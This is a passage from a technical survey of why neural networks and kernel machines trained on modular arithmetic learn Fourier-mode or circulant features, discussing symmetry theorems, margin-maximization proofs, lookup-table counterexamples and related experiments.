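√(1/2 − L/|G|) / (√(|G| + L) + 1)

where L is the largest entry of W†W − |G|·I in absolute value, and is at most |G|/2. For exactly orthogonal weights the limit is 0.20 for a group of six elements and 0.06 for Z_113, where a neuron's weight vector has length 10.6. For larger groups, then, the guarantee covers only networks that are very nearly invariant.

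### Adding the neurons together

Ordinary networks don't return each neuron's output separately. Later layers combine them, and the combination can be invariant when no single neuron is. Proposition 15 handles this case for networks whose first layer has complex weights and whose later layers are real. It needs three further conditions:

- the first-layer neurons have mutually orthogonal weights of length 1;
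- for signals close to zero, the later layers simply compute a weighted sum Σ_i a_i·σ(W_ix) plus a constant, with coefficients a_i that are nonzero and all different;
- σ is smooth and has a nonzero second derivative of a certain kind at 0, as |z|² does.

The proof is easiest to follow for σ(z) = |z|². Near zero, the output is then a quadratic function of the signal, given by a matrix M. The eigenvectors of M are the neurons' weight vectors, up to complex conjugation, and the eigenvalues are the coefficients a_i. If the output is invariant, M commutes with shifts (it is circulant), so a shift carries each eigenvector to an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Since no two neurons share an eigenvalue, a shift can only multiply each neuron's weights by a phase, so the weights form a Fourier mode by the third step of the earlier proof.

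The unequal coefficients supply the step from a circulant matrix to wave-shaped neurons that was missing from the argument from symmetry. Without them, the conclusion does not follow. For example, if each of p neurons reads a different entry of the signal and all have coefficient 1, the output is Σ_a |x_a|², which no shift changes. These neurons satisfy all the other conditions, but their weights are one-hot vectors.

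Marchetti and colleagues point out that randomly chosen coefficients almost always differ. That is a weak reason to assume they differ in an invariant network, because neurons that trade places under a shift must have equal coefficients for the output to stay the same. The orthogonality condition is also restrictive because it allows at most as many neurons as input entries, whereas the network of He and colleagues had 512 neurons with 23 input weights each. Marchetti and colleagues leave open whether attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different positions, fits the framework.

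### Real weights and a limited set of inputs

The networks that learn modular addition have real weights, and the first limitation that Marchetti and colleagues list is that their theory needs complex ones. The difference is large. Suppose that a single neuron has real weights and the output (Wx)². The second step of the proof still works, but the only real numbers of modulus 1 are 1 and −1. Shifting by one place therefore multiplies all the weights by 1 or by −1. After p such shifts the weights are back where they started, so for odd p the factor must be 1. The weights are then constant, and the neuron responds in the same way to every a. (For even p, weights that alternate between 1 and −1 are also possible.)

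A complex neuron with output |Wx|² is equivalent to a pair of real neurons, since |Wx|² = (Re W·x)² + (Im W·x)² for a real signal. If W is a Fourier mode, the pair consists of a cosine and a sine. A real version of the theorem would have to treat the two neurons in such a pair together. *Harmonics of Learning* takes a step toward this in an appendix, which notes that one of the lemmas also holds for real matrices, with orthogonal matrices in place of unitary ones. For odd p, two real neurons whose squares add up to an invariant output must be a cosine and a sine of one frequency, or have constant weights.

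This conclusion no longer holds with more neurons. The sum of the squares of all neurons is xᵀ(WᵀW)x, which is invariant exactly when the Gram matrix WᵀW is circulant. The five bump-shaped neurons from the earlier example satisfy this condition because a shift only permutes them. For real neurons with equal output weights, the theorem therefore reduces to a statement about the Gram matrix.

The theorem also requires invariance for every signal, while a network trained on modular addition receives only one-hot vectors. If a complex neuron receives one number g as a one-hot vector x, then Wx is W(g). Invariance then requires |W(g)| to be the same for all g but does not constrain the phases, so any p complex numbers of modulus 1 satisfy it. A network that adds correctly can also lose its invariance on other signals. For example, two squared neurons can compute (x_0 + x_1)² − (x_0 − x_1)² = 4·x_0·x_1.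 This is zero for every one-hot x, so adding it to a score leaves the score unchanged on all p² training examples, but it breaks the symmetry for signals with several nonzero entries.

### What the theorem gives for modular addition

Modular addition is invariant under (a, b) → (a+s, b−s). To apply the theorem, we treat the two one-hot vectors as one signal with 2p entries, where a shift moves the first p entries forwards and the last p backwards. Marchetti and colleagues allow signals made of several copies of the group, as long as no nonzero shift leaves an entry in place.

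Let a complex neuron have weights u(a) and v(b), and suppose that its output |z|² is invariant for all signals. The same proof gives u(a+s) = c(s)·u(a) and v(b−s) = c(s)·v(b), so that

u(a) = U·exp(2πika/p) and v(b) = V·exp(−2πikb/p)

for two complex constants U and V. The two inputs share one frequency. For the numbers a and b the neuron's output is

|u(a) + v(b)|² = |U|² + |V|² + 2|U||V|·cos(2πk(a+b)/p + θ)

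where θ is the difference between the phases of U and V. The output depends on a and b only through their sum, so one complex neuron already has the symmetry of the task.

A real neuron with the same frequency does not. Write α = 2πka/p + φ₁ and β = 2πkb/p + φ₂. Then

(cos α + cos β)² = 1 + ½cos 2α + ½cos 2β + cos(α−β) + cos(α+β)

Only the constant and the last term depend on a+b alone. The other three change when a goes up by one and b goes down by one, so the neuron breaks the symmetry the theorem assumes, even though its weights are perfect waves.

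The unwanted terms can cancel between neurons. Suppose many neurons share the frequency k, their phases φ₁ and φ₂ are spread evenly around the circle, and each has the output weights cos(2πkc/p + φ₁ + φ₂). Averaging over the phases leaves ½cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), which depends only on a+b and c. In a quadratic network trained on addition modulo 20, *Alternating Gradient Flows* found that the neurons formed groups by frequency and spread their phases within each group, which suits this cancellation. The invariance of real networks is thus a property of the sum over neurons, and the theorem applies only to single neurons.

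### A lookup table with perfect symmetry

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, construct a network that solves modular addition without waves. It has the usual two layers and σ(x) = x², and it memorizes the addition table. For each pair (a₀, b₀) it has two neurons:

- the first has u = 1 at a₀, v = 1 at b₀ and w = 1/4 at a₀+b₀;
- the second has u = 1 at a₀, v = −1 at b₀ and w = −1/4 at a₀+b₀.

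All their other weights are zero. If the input is (a₀, b₀), the first neuron contributes (1+1)²/4 = 1 to the score of the right answer and the second contributes 0. If only one of the two numbers matches, the contributions are 1/4 and −1/4, which cancel. If neither matches, both contributions are zero. So the right answer always gets a score of 1 and every other answer gets 0.

This takes 2p² neurons, which is 98 for p = 7 and 25,538 for p = 113. Up to sign and scale, every weight vector is one-hot, so its Fourier transform has the same magnitude at all p frequencies, the opposite of a single-frequency neuron. Morwani and colleagues say training doesn't produce such solutions because these solutions have a smaller margin.

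The network is still perfectly symmetric under shifts of the task. Shifting the first input by s, the second by t and the answer by s+t turns the two neurons for (a₀, b₀) into the two neurons for (a₀+s, b₀+t), which are already in the network. Every such shift therefore permutes the neurons and leaves the network as a whole unchanged.

The Gram matrix of the input weights is circulant too. For the first input, the entry for two different numbers is zero, because no neuron has weight on both. The entry for a number a with itself is the number of neurons that respond to a, which is 2p because there are two for each of the p values of b. The Gram matrix is therefore 2p times the identity. The second input gives the same matrix, and the products between u and v cancel because of the opposite signs. Every nonzero vector is an eigenvector of this matrix, including the Fourier modes.

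Asking for symmetry on all signals doesn't exclude the lookup table either. If x and y are arbitrary lists of p numbers instead of one-hot vectors, its score for the answer c is

f_c(x, y) = Σ_a x_a·y_{c−a}

This is the cyclic convolution of x and y, and it is equivariant for every pair of signals. The Fourier transform turns a convolution into products of coefficients of equal frequency. Each frequency other than 0 needs four products of a cosine or sine sum of x with one of y, and two squared neurons can compute each product. A network of 4p−2 single-frequency neurons, 26 for p = 7 and 450 for p = 113, can therefore compute exactly the same function as the network of one-hot vectors. Its weights are all waves, which are constant in two of the neurons. No theorem can derive these waves from the function alone, because the one-hot network computes that function without them.

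Proposition 15 excludes the lookup table through one condition, that all coefficients must be different. For a fixed answer c, 2p neurons contribute to the score. Their weight vectors, each with 2p entries, are mutually orthogonal and can be rescaled to length 1. The score is still invariant under the shift (a+s, b−s) if one allows complex signals and replaces the square with |z|². But half of the coefficients equal one positive number and the other half equal its negative. The shift permutes the p neurons with the positive coefficient among themselves, and likewise the p neurons with the negative one. These permutations would be impossible if all coefficients were different.

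### Symmetry of the function, the set of neurons and a single neuron

These examples separate three properties. The function that a network computes can be symmetric. The set of neurons can be symmetric, meaning that shifts only permute them. A single neuron can also be symmetric by itself, meaning that shifting its weights changes at most their phase. The lookup table has the first two properties but not the third. The network of 4p−2 waves has only the first. Shifting one of its cosines gives a cosine with a phase that no neuron in the network has.

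Agrawal and Ostrowski (2022) prove in *A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks* that symmetry of the function does imply symmetry of the set of neurons for ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose output is invariant under a finite group. After redundant neurons are merged and any purely linear part is collected, each group element permutes the remaining neurons, possibly reversing the signs of some weights. If the group is cyclic of odd prime order p, every neuron with non-constant weights must then belong to a family of p shifted copies. Both a wave at p different phases and a bump at p different positions fit this description.

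Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, extend the idea to deeper networks and to equivariance. They assume that the parameters are identifiable, meaning roughly that two settings compute the same function only if a symmetry of the hidden layers connects them. The group then acts on every hidden layer, and with tanh activations it does so by permuting neurons and flipping signs. The assumption fails for wide quadratic networks, since the lookup table and the network of waves compute the same function but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. For deep ReLU networks, identifiability is still an open problem.

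Their experiments produced both kinds of neuron together. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and in the second half of training rewarded the networks for treating mirror images consistently. With tanh, some first-layer neurons had mirror-symmetric weights, while others had a partner with the mirrored weights, sometimes with the opposite sign. Mirroring generates a group of two elements, whose Fourier modes are the symmetric and antisymmetric patterns. The neurons with symmetric weights are therefore Fourier modes of this group, but the partnered neurons need not be. In a network with eight attention heads, two heads swapped roles when the image was mirrored. Shahverdi and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't explain how training reaches an equivariant solution or which action of the group it produces.

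*Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Maass Martínez and Fontbona, 2024) gives a partial answer for very wide networks. It describes a network by the distribution of its neurons' weights. The distribution is weakly invariant if the group leaves it unchanged as a whole, and strongly invariant if the group leaves every neuron's weights unchanged. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, and under technical assumptions, the paper proves that training on symmetric data keeps a weakly invariant distribution weakly invariant. This supports the original argument's assumption that symmetry survives training. Strong invariance would leave only constant weights, which are useless for modular addition. Weak invariance allows both waves with evenly spread phases and the one-hot neurons of the lookup table.

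## The largest-margin network for modular addition

A lookup table and a network of waves both have the full symmetry of modular addition, so symmetry alone can't explain why a network would learn one rather than the other. They differ in how large their weights must be to separate the right answer from the wrong ones by a given margin. Morwani and colleagues prove that, for one particular measure of weight size, the networks with the largest margin for a given size consist entirely of single-frequency neurons.

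### Small weights and large margins

A network's margin is the smallest gap, over all p² pairs, between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong answer. Scaling up the weights widens every gap, so networks can be compared fairly only when their weights have the same size. When σ(x) = x², each term of a score is a product of three weights, two from the squared sum and one from the output, so doubling every weight multiplies all scores by eight. The normalized margin is the margin after rescaling the weights to norm 1.

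Suppose that training minimizes cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, plus a penalty of λ times the norm to the power r. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that as λ goes to zero, the normalized margin of the global minimum approaches the largest value any network of that architecture can have. If the scores grow as the cube of the weights, a network with norm R and normalized margin γ has a loss of roughly exp(−R³γ) + λRʳ. A network with a larger γ reaches the same first term with a smaller R, so its penalty is smaller. The theorem holds for any norm, and for any network whose scores scale as a fixed power of its weights.

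Morwani and colleagues chose an unusual norm. Let n_i be the Euclidean length of all 3p weights of neuron i, so that n_i² is the sum of their squares. Ordinary weight decay penalizes Σ n_i², but the L_{2,3} norm is

‖θ‖_{2,3} = (Σ_i n_i³)^{1/3}

The cube in the L_{2,3} norm matches the cubic growth of the scores. For example, two identical neurons at 0.794 times the original length can replace a single neuron without changing any score. The replacement leaves Σ n_i³ unchanged but raises Σ n_i² by 26 per cent. The L_{2,3} norm therefore doesn't depend on how many identical neurons a computation is split across, and the proof relies on this.

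### What the theorem says

Theorem 7 covers networks with squared activations and at least 4(p−1) hidden neurons, for a prime p > 2 and a dataset of all p² pairs. The largest normalized margin is

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p · (p−1))

For p = 71 this is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, and the required width is 280. Every network with this margin has the following properties, apart from neurons whose weights are all zero:

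- Each neuron has a single frequency k between 1 and (p−1)/2. Its weights are u(a) = r·cos(2πka/p + φ₁), v(b) = r·cos(2πkb/p + φ₂) and w(c) = r·cos(2πkc/p + φ₃), with the same amplitude r in all three.
- The phases satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃.
- Each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

These are the neurons that Gromov wrote down, here derived from the margin. The lookup table has a normalized margin of at most 0.385/p², reached when the weights inside each neuron are balanced as well as possible. For p = 71, that is 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, about a sixth of the maximum. A smallest gap of 10 requires an L_{2,3} norm of 28 with the waves and 51 with the lookup table.

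### From the margin to a sum over frequencies

The margin is the smallest gap over all examples, which is awkward to maximize directly, so Morwani and colleagues work with a weighted average of the gaps instead. An average can't be smaller than the smallest gap, so for any weighting, the highest average any network can reach is an upper limit on the margin. A network whose margin equals that limit must be optimal.

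The proof needs a weighting for which the limit is attainable, and Morwani and colleagues guess the uniform one because the dataset is symmetric. This is a good guess because no other weighting gives a lower limit. Shifts carry any pair (a, b) to any other pair and don't change a network's norm, so all p² shifted versions of a weighting give the same limit. Their average is the uniform weighting, which can't give a higher one.

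The highest-scoring wrong answer is also hard to work with, because which answer it is depends on all the neurons together. Morwani and colleagues replace its score with the average score of the wrong answers. The resulting class-weighted margin is never smaller than the true margin, and it is a sum with one term per neuron, so one can optimize each neuron separately.

For a neuron with weights u, v and w, the score of the right answer is

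(u(a) + v(b))²·w(a+b) = u(a)²·w(a+b) + v(b)²·w(a+b) + 2u(a)·v(b)·w(a+b)

The terms with u(a)² and v(b)² don't help. If a stays fixed while b varies, a+b runs through all p answers, so on average u(a)²·w contributes as much to the wrong answers as to the right one. The same holds for v(b)²·w. Only the product of all three weights matters. Writing u, v and w as sums of Fourier modes and averaging over a and b then cancels every product of mismatched frequencies. The neuron's average class-weighted margin is

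(2/((p−1)p²)) · Σ_{j≠0} û(j)·v̂(j)·ŵ(−j)

Shift symmetry explains which products û(j)·v̂(k)·ŵ(l) appear in the average. Shifting u by s, v by t and w by s+t leaves the average unchanged but multiplies each product by a phase, which equals 1 for all s and t only if j = k = −l. Shift symmetry alone would still allow a different coefficient for each frequency. For prime p, the coefficients are equal because addition has another symmetry. Multiplying a, b and their sum by the same nonzero number keeps the sum correct, and it can turn any nonzero frequency into any other.

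Since the weights are real, the terms for j and p−j are complex conjugates. Together they give 2|û(j)||v̂(j)||ŵ(j)|·cos(φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃), with the phases taken at frequency j. Changing the phases doesn't change the norm, so the best neuron has φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, which makes the cosine 1. Symmetry alone doesn't determine φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃, but maximizing the margin sets it to zero.

### Why each neuron keeps one frequency

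Let z_j be the share of the neuron's squared length at frequency j, counting u, v and w together. For a given z_j, the product of the three amplitudes is largest when they are equal, and it is then proportional to z_j^{3/2}. The problem is then to maximize Σ z_j^{3/2} with the shares adding up to 1. The table compares this cubic objective with a quadratic one in which all frequencies have the same eigenvalue.

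| Division of the squared length | Cubic objective, Σ z^{3/2} | Quadratic objective, Σ z |
|---|---|---|
| All at one frequency | 1 | 1 |
| 90 per cent at one, 10 per cent at another | 0.89 | 1 |
| Evenly over two frequencies | 0.71 | 1 |
| Evenly over 35 frequencies (all of them for p = 71) | 0.17 | 1 |

Halving a frequency's share divides each of its three amplitudes by √2, so their product falls to 0.35 of its original value. Two frequencies with half each therefore add up to only 0.71 of what one frequency would give alone. Any split among several frequencies lowers the total in this way, so a neuron does best by using a single frequency.

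With a quadratic objective, single-frequency weights have no advantage. Suppose a linear network with scores f_c(a) = Σ_i w_i(c)·u_i(a) is trained to repeat its input a. The task has the same cyclic symmetry, and a similar calculation gives a sum of û(j)·ŵ(−j), with two factors instead of three. Every way of dividing the squared length among the frequencies gives the same result, so a bump with mean zero is as good as a wave. The months example had no such tie only because its eigenvalues differed.

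Symmetry thus explains why each frequency in the sum multiplies only itself. Each neuron has a single frequency because three weights are multiplied under a limit on their squares. A circulant Gram matrix couldn't explain the single frequency.

The effect is stronger when there are more numbers to add. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to sums of k numbers, using the activation xᵏ, the L_{2,k+1} norm and at least 2^{2k−2}·(p−1) neurons. Each neuron again has one frequency, and every frequency appears. Scores contain products of k+1 weights, so for k = 4 an even split over two frequencies scores only 0.35.

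### Combining the best neurons

All the best neurons have the same average class-weighted margin, whatever their frequency and phases, and so does any mixture of them under the L_{2,3} norm. But the average equals the true margin only if every example has the same margin and all wrong answers get the same output. Morwani and colleagues construct a mixture that meets both conditions. As in the network of 4p−2 waves, eight squared neurons produce cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) for each frequency k, which makes 4(p−1) neurons in all. Up to a common factor, the sum over all frequencies is (p−1)/2 for the right answer and −1/2 for every wrong one.

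Because one network reaches the upper limit, every largest-margin network must reach it too. Such a network can therefore contain only the best neurons, and the gaps between the right answer's score and each wrong answer's score must all be equal. The output weights of the best neurons add up to zero, so the network's scores also add up to zero. At norm 1, every largest-margin network therefore gives the right answer a score of γ*(1 − 1/p) and each wrong answer −γ*/p. The lookup table computes the same function up to a constant and a scale factor, so maximizing the margin selects among different weights for the same function.

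The symmetry of the scores, which the argument from symmetry had to assume, is here a consequence of having the largest margin.

The same function leads to the prediction that all frequencies appear. A single peak at c = a+b contains every nonzero frequency in equal measure, and a neuron of frequency k can supply only the part that varies as cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). If one frequency were missing, the wrong answers could not all have the same score. Each frequency must also account for an equal share of Σ n_i³, which is 1/35 of the total for p = 71. The calculation doesn't fix the number of neurons, since a few neurons with large weight norms can produce the same output as many with small ones.

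### Other symmetric norms

The waves depend on the Euclidean length inside each neuron as much as on the symmetry. Many norms treat all p numbers alike, as the L_{2,3} norm does, but they don't all lead to waves. Suppose that n_i is the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's weights instead of its Euclidean length. The neuron's average class-weighted margin is linear in each of u, v and w when the other two are fixed. For a given sum of absolute values, a linear function is largest when only one entry is nonzero. The best neurons are therefore one-hot, and for p = 71 each has about 72 times the average class-weighted margin of a wave with the same sum. The rest of the proof still holds for networks with at least 2p² neurons, and the largest-margin network is the lookup table.

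The size of the largest single weight is another symmetric norm. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) use it because earlier work links it to Adam, the optimizer in many of these experiments. They prove that quadratic networks with a large margin relative to this norm can learn modular addition from about p^{5/3} of the p² pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. Unlike Theorem 7, their result doesn't require the full dataset, but it concerns accuracy on new pairs and doesn't describe the weights.

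A pure cosine isn't optimal under this norm either. If v and w are cosines, replacing the cosine u with its sign (+1 or −1 in each entry) raises the neuron's average by about 27 per cent without raising its largest weight. Yet He and colleagues trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and their neurons matched cosines almost perfectly. The norm that describes an optimizer's long-run behavior may poorly predict the weights it has reached when training stops.

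### Experiments with 71 numbers

Morwani and colleagues tested the theorem by training two networks with 500 hidden neurons on all pairs for p = 71. They ran gradient descent for 40,000 steps and doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, because the gradient shrinks exponentially late in training. One network had squared activations and a small L_{2,3} penalty, and the other had ReLU activations and an ordinary L₂ penalty.

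The strongest frequency's share of the power in each neuron's Fourier spectrum varied widely at the start of training. By the end, it was almost exactly 1 for all neurons in the quadratic network, whose normalized margin approached γ*, and about 0.9 in the ReLU network. Both networks used all frequencies, with nearly equal numbers of neurons for each.

The two networks differ in both activation and penalty, so comparing them doesn't show which difference causes the remaining 10 per cent. A calculation by He and colleagues suggests that it is the activation. Even if the input weights of a ReLU neuron form a pure wave, the gradient for its output weights contains multiples of that frequency. For large p, the part at twice the frequency is a fifth as large as the main part, and the parts at higher multiples are smaller still.

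Li and colleagues found the same pattern for sums of four numbers modulo 47. They trained a network with 2,944 neurons, exactly the width their theorem requires, on half of the 47⁴ possible inputs. Almost all of each neuron's power was in one frequency, and the frequencies were spread nearly evenly across the neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports a nearly even spread, for two-layer networks trained on all input pairs for a generalized form of modular addition.

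The evidence is mixed. Mohamadi and colleagues remark that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution, which has the same form as the neurons in Theorem 7. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues used only a few frequencies, contrary to the prediction, but the theorem doesn't cover its architecture or training on only part of the data.

### The best network and the trained network

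Morwani and colleagues say that experiments suggest their results may carry over to other architectures and norms, but their proof does not extend to ordinary weight decay. Under that penalty, the cubic effect also operates between neurons, so a single long neuron has a higher average class-weighted margin than two shorter ones with the same sum of squared weights. Maximizing the average would put all the weight into one neuron, which can't get all the sums right. The average margin then no longer equals the true margin, and the largest-margin network for the ordinary L₂ norm remains unknown. Accordingly, He and colleagues call the L_{2,3} penalty non-standard.

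Morwani and colleagues also point out that the theorem describes the landscape of solutions, not the course of training. The result of Wei and colleagues is about the global minimum, which gradient descent might not find. Wei and colleagues do prove that a noisy version of gradient descent finds it for infinitely wide two-layer networks, but only when scores grow as the square of the weights, and here they grow as the cube. For training without any penalty, Morwani and colleagues cite other theorems, which show that the weights tend towards a direction satisfying the first-order conditions for a maximum of the margin, though this direction might not be the global maximum.

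He and colleagues link the theorem to the start of training. When all weights are small, the cross-entropy loss is approximately a constant minus the sum, over all pairs, of the difference between the right answer's score and the mean score. That sum is, up to a factor, the class-weighted margin that Morwani and colleagues maximize. The sum of û(j)·v̂(j)·ŵ(−j) therefore drives early training even without an L_{2,3} penalty, although nothing at that stage holds the norm fixed.

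However, a single neuron can fail to become a wave. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) studies one ReLU neuron trained on all pairs without weight decay, for prime p of at least 5. In the simplest example, the neuron starts out active only for the pair (0, 0), and its output weight for the right answer, 0, is lower than for the other answers. Gradient flow lowers u(0) + v(0) until the neuron is inactive for every pair and its weights stop changing. All entries but one are equal in each of u, v and w, so every frequency has the same share of the power, about 3 per cent for p = 71.

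This happens for a whole region of starting weights around the example, so it has positive probability under Gaussian initialization. Memana also describes a region where the neuron stays active and memorizes the answer to one pair, again with its power spread evenly over the frequencies. Neither case contradicts Theorem 7, which requires at least 4(p−1) neurons and concerns the optimum under a penalty. A single neuron can't solve the task, but its loss has the full symmetry of modular addition, and gradient flow can still leave it with something close to a row of the lookup table.

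## Circulant features in kernel machines and neural networks

*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) shows that kernel machines, which make predictions from similarities between examples, can learn the cyclic structure of modular addition without hidden neurons or gradient descent. The algorithm learns a matrix with circulant blocks, and trained networks contain a similar matrix. Because kernel machines have no neurons, the result doesn't explain why a neuron in a network has a single frequency. But it allows an experiment in which the circulant pattern is in place before learning starts.

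### A kernel machine that learns features

A kernel k(x, x′) is a measure of how similar two inputs are. A kernel machine trained on the examples x_1, …, x_n makes the prediction

f(x) = Σ_j α_j · k(x, x_j)

Solving one system of linear equations gives the coefficients α_j that fit every training example exactly, so the training error is zero from the start. An ordinary kernel machine can't learn which features of the input matter, because its kernel stays fixed.

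A Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) adds this ability. Its kernel contains a matrix M with a row and a column for each of the 2p input entries. Mallinar and colleagues used a quadratic kernel, (xᵀMx′)², and a Gaussian one, exp(−(x−x′)ᵀM(x−x′)/2.5). They started with the identity matrix for M and repeated three steps:

1. Fit the kernel machine to the training pairs, using the current M.
2. Compute the average gradient outer product, G = (1/n) · Σ_j J(x_j)ᵀJ(x_j), where J(x) contains the derivatives of the p output scores with respect to the 2p input entries.
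3. Replace M with the square root of G, which amounts to transforming the inputs before the next fit.

*K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) compares G to a covariance matrix of gradients. A diagonal entry measures how strongly the scores respond to one input entry, and an off-diagonal entry measures how similarly the scores respond to two input entries. Step 3 therefore amplifies the directions that affect the scores most.

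With p = 61 and the quadratic kernel, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for the first eight iterations, and the error on them barely changed. Accuracy then jumped to 100 per cent. The same thing happened for subtraction, multiplication and division. Researchers call this delayed, sudden improvement grokking, and had previously studied it mostly in neural networks.

The matrix M changed much more gradually. For addition and subtraction it ended up close to the form

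```
A  Cᵀ
C  A
```

The block A compares entries of the same input and is a multiple of the identity plus a constant. The block C links the entries of one input to those of the other and is circulant. Its constant diagonals may run the other way, so that C depends on a+b instead of a−b. Mallinar and colleagues call both patterns circulant, since reversing the order of one input turns one pattern into the other.

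To track the pattern, they defined the circulant deviation, which measures how much C changes when each entry is replaced by the average along its diagonal, with diagonals wrapping around the edges of the matrix. It is the sum of the squared changes divided by the sum of the squared original entries. It is 0 for a circulant matrix and about 0.98 for a 61-by-61 matrix of independent random entries with mean zero. During the first ten iterations, the circulant deviation fell almost linearly, while the test error showed little improvement. In a separate run with p = 97, forcing C to be exactly circulant at each iteration made the algorithm generalize sooner.

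Because of the form of A, all frequencies other than 0 have the same eigenvalue in that block. A single frequency is enough to solve the task, with a cosine and a sine for each input, and M would then have a rank of only 4. Mallinar and colleagues point out that neither the RFM nor their networks learned such a low-rank solution.

### The same blocks in trained networks

Mallinar and colleagues also trained networks of 1,024 neurons with quadratic activations on half of the 3,721 pairs. The Gram matrix of the input weights, WᵀW, had the same block structure as M. Its correlation with the square root of G, computed for the trained networks, was 0.955 for addition, 0.942 for subtraction, 0.924 for multiplication and 0.929 for division.

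They take this as evidence that networks learn features through G, a hypothesis known as the neural feature ansatz. A correlation at the end of training shows that the two matrices are similar, but not that one produces the other. In another test, penalizing the trace of G during training led to grokking, as did ordinary weight decay, while training without any penalty did not.

Other results weaken the case for G specifically. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) proposes a different matrix for the update step, and the resulting algorithm also groks addition modulo 61. Pasternak found that RFMs fell behind neural networks when the training data contained wrong labels, some answers were much more common than others, or the numbers were encoded in a more complex way. The parallel between RFMs and neural networks is therefore limited, but the circulant pattern doesn't depend on the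 details of either.

### Random circulant inputs

If circulant features make generalization possible, supplying them in advance should help. Mallinar and colleagues filled the first column of C with random numbers between 0 and 1 and shifted it to get the other columns. They put this C into the block matrix above, with A equal to the identity matrix with 1/p subtracted from every entry. Then they multiplied each pair of one-hot vectors by the fourth root of the whole block matrix and trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine on the result.

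This machine learned modular addition and did better than the RFM that had to learn its features. Transforming the inputs also helped neural networks. When trained on 17.5 per cent of the pairs (about 650), networks with transformed inputs reached 100 per cent accuracy within several hundred epochs (passes through the training data), while those with plain one-hot inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

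The first column of this matrix is random and contains every frequency. A random circulant matrix is enough for generalization, so the handful of frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer is not necessary.

The identity matrix also respects the shift, but multiplying by it leaves the one-hot inputs unchanged, and the ordinary kernel machine then fails. The identity commutes with every permutation of the p numbers, whereas for a random circulant matrix, the only permutations it commutes with are almost surely the shifts. After the random transformation, 3 is as similar to 4 as 4 is to 5, but the similarity between 3 and 5 is generally different. The inputs now carry the cyclic order, which one-hot vectors lack. The transformation therefore helps because it has the shift symmetry without the much larger symmetry under all permutations.

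Mallinar and colleagues report that ordinary kernel machines generalize whether the entries of the random matrix C depend on a−b or on a+b, so the direction of the diagonals mattered less.

### A theorem about prescribed features

Theorem 5.1 in the same paper connects circulant features to a Fourier formula for modular arithmetic. It is stated for subtraction and uses a quadratic kernel trained on all p² pairs. Each answer c has its own matrix M_c, with zeros in the diagonal blocks and the matrices Sᶜ and S⁻ᶜ in the other two, where S is a shift by one place. For inputs x and y, the score of the answer c is then

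f_c(x, y) = Σ_a x_a · y_{a−c}

This is the counterpart, for subtraction, of the convolution that the lookup table of Morwani and colleagues computes. Written in Fourier modes, it is the formula that earlier work found in trained networks. (Working through the proof for inputs other than one-hot pairs leaves an extra term, but it is the same for every answer and so doesn't affect which one wins.)

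The theorem's assumptions are narrow. It assumes that all pairs are seen in training, so it doesn't explain generalization from part of the table. It also uses p separate matrices, fixed in advance, whereas an RFM learns one matrix for all answers. Each fixed matrix nearly contains the solution, since its off-diagonal blocks are the table of pairs with a−b = c and its transpose.

The Fourier form of the score doesn't imply that the learner's weights are waves, just as it didn't for the lookup table. Mallinar and colleagues conjecture that a similar mechanism lets an RFM with other circulant matrices succeed on a fraction of the data.

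### Multiplication as a control

Multiplication can test whether the stripes come from labelling the numbers in order from 0 to p−1, because its cyclic order is different. For p = 7, the successive powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every nonzero number once. Multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents. For example, 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, and their product is 12, which equals 5 modulo 7, the fifth power. The exponent, called the discrete logarithm, turns multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo p into addition modulo p−1.

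When Mallinar and colleagues trained the RFM on multiplication modulo 61, the blocks of M showed no recognizable pattern at first. Reordering the rows and columns by the discrete logarithm to base 2 made the blocks circulant. The same was true of the networks. The paper proves that any other base whose powers cover all the nonzero numbers would also reveal the pattern. Transforming the inputs with a random circulant matrix helped with multiplication too, as long as the matrix was circulant after the same reordering.

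The one-hot vectors and the algorithm were the same as for addition and only the answers changed, so the symmetry comes from the task, not the labels. The relevant Fourier modes are those of Z_60, which look like waves only when plotted along the powers of 2.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, made a similar comparison for small transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97, but examined the main directions in which the attention weights moved during training rather than the final weights. Xu nudged the weights along each direction, measured how much the network's internal activations changed for each input pair, and averaged these changes over pairs with the same answer. Xu then computed how much of the variation belonged to the strongest frequency.

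For addition, this share was as high as 0.40, compared with 0.021 if all frequencies contributed equally. For multiplication, it was at most 0.11 in the usual order. Ordering by discrete logarithm instead gave all three leading directions the same strongest frequency and raised the first direction's share from 0.054 to 0.32. The same reordering reduced the shares for addition to between a fifth and a third of their former values.

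Subtraction fits less well, even though it has the same cyclic symmetry as addition. Its three leading directions had three different frequencies, and their shares were no higher than those of less important directions. Xu reports this as a negative result. Even in the cases that fit better, more than half of the variation lay outside the strongest frequency, so the comparison between orderings is better evidence than the shares.

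### Where the cyclic order comes from

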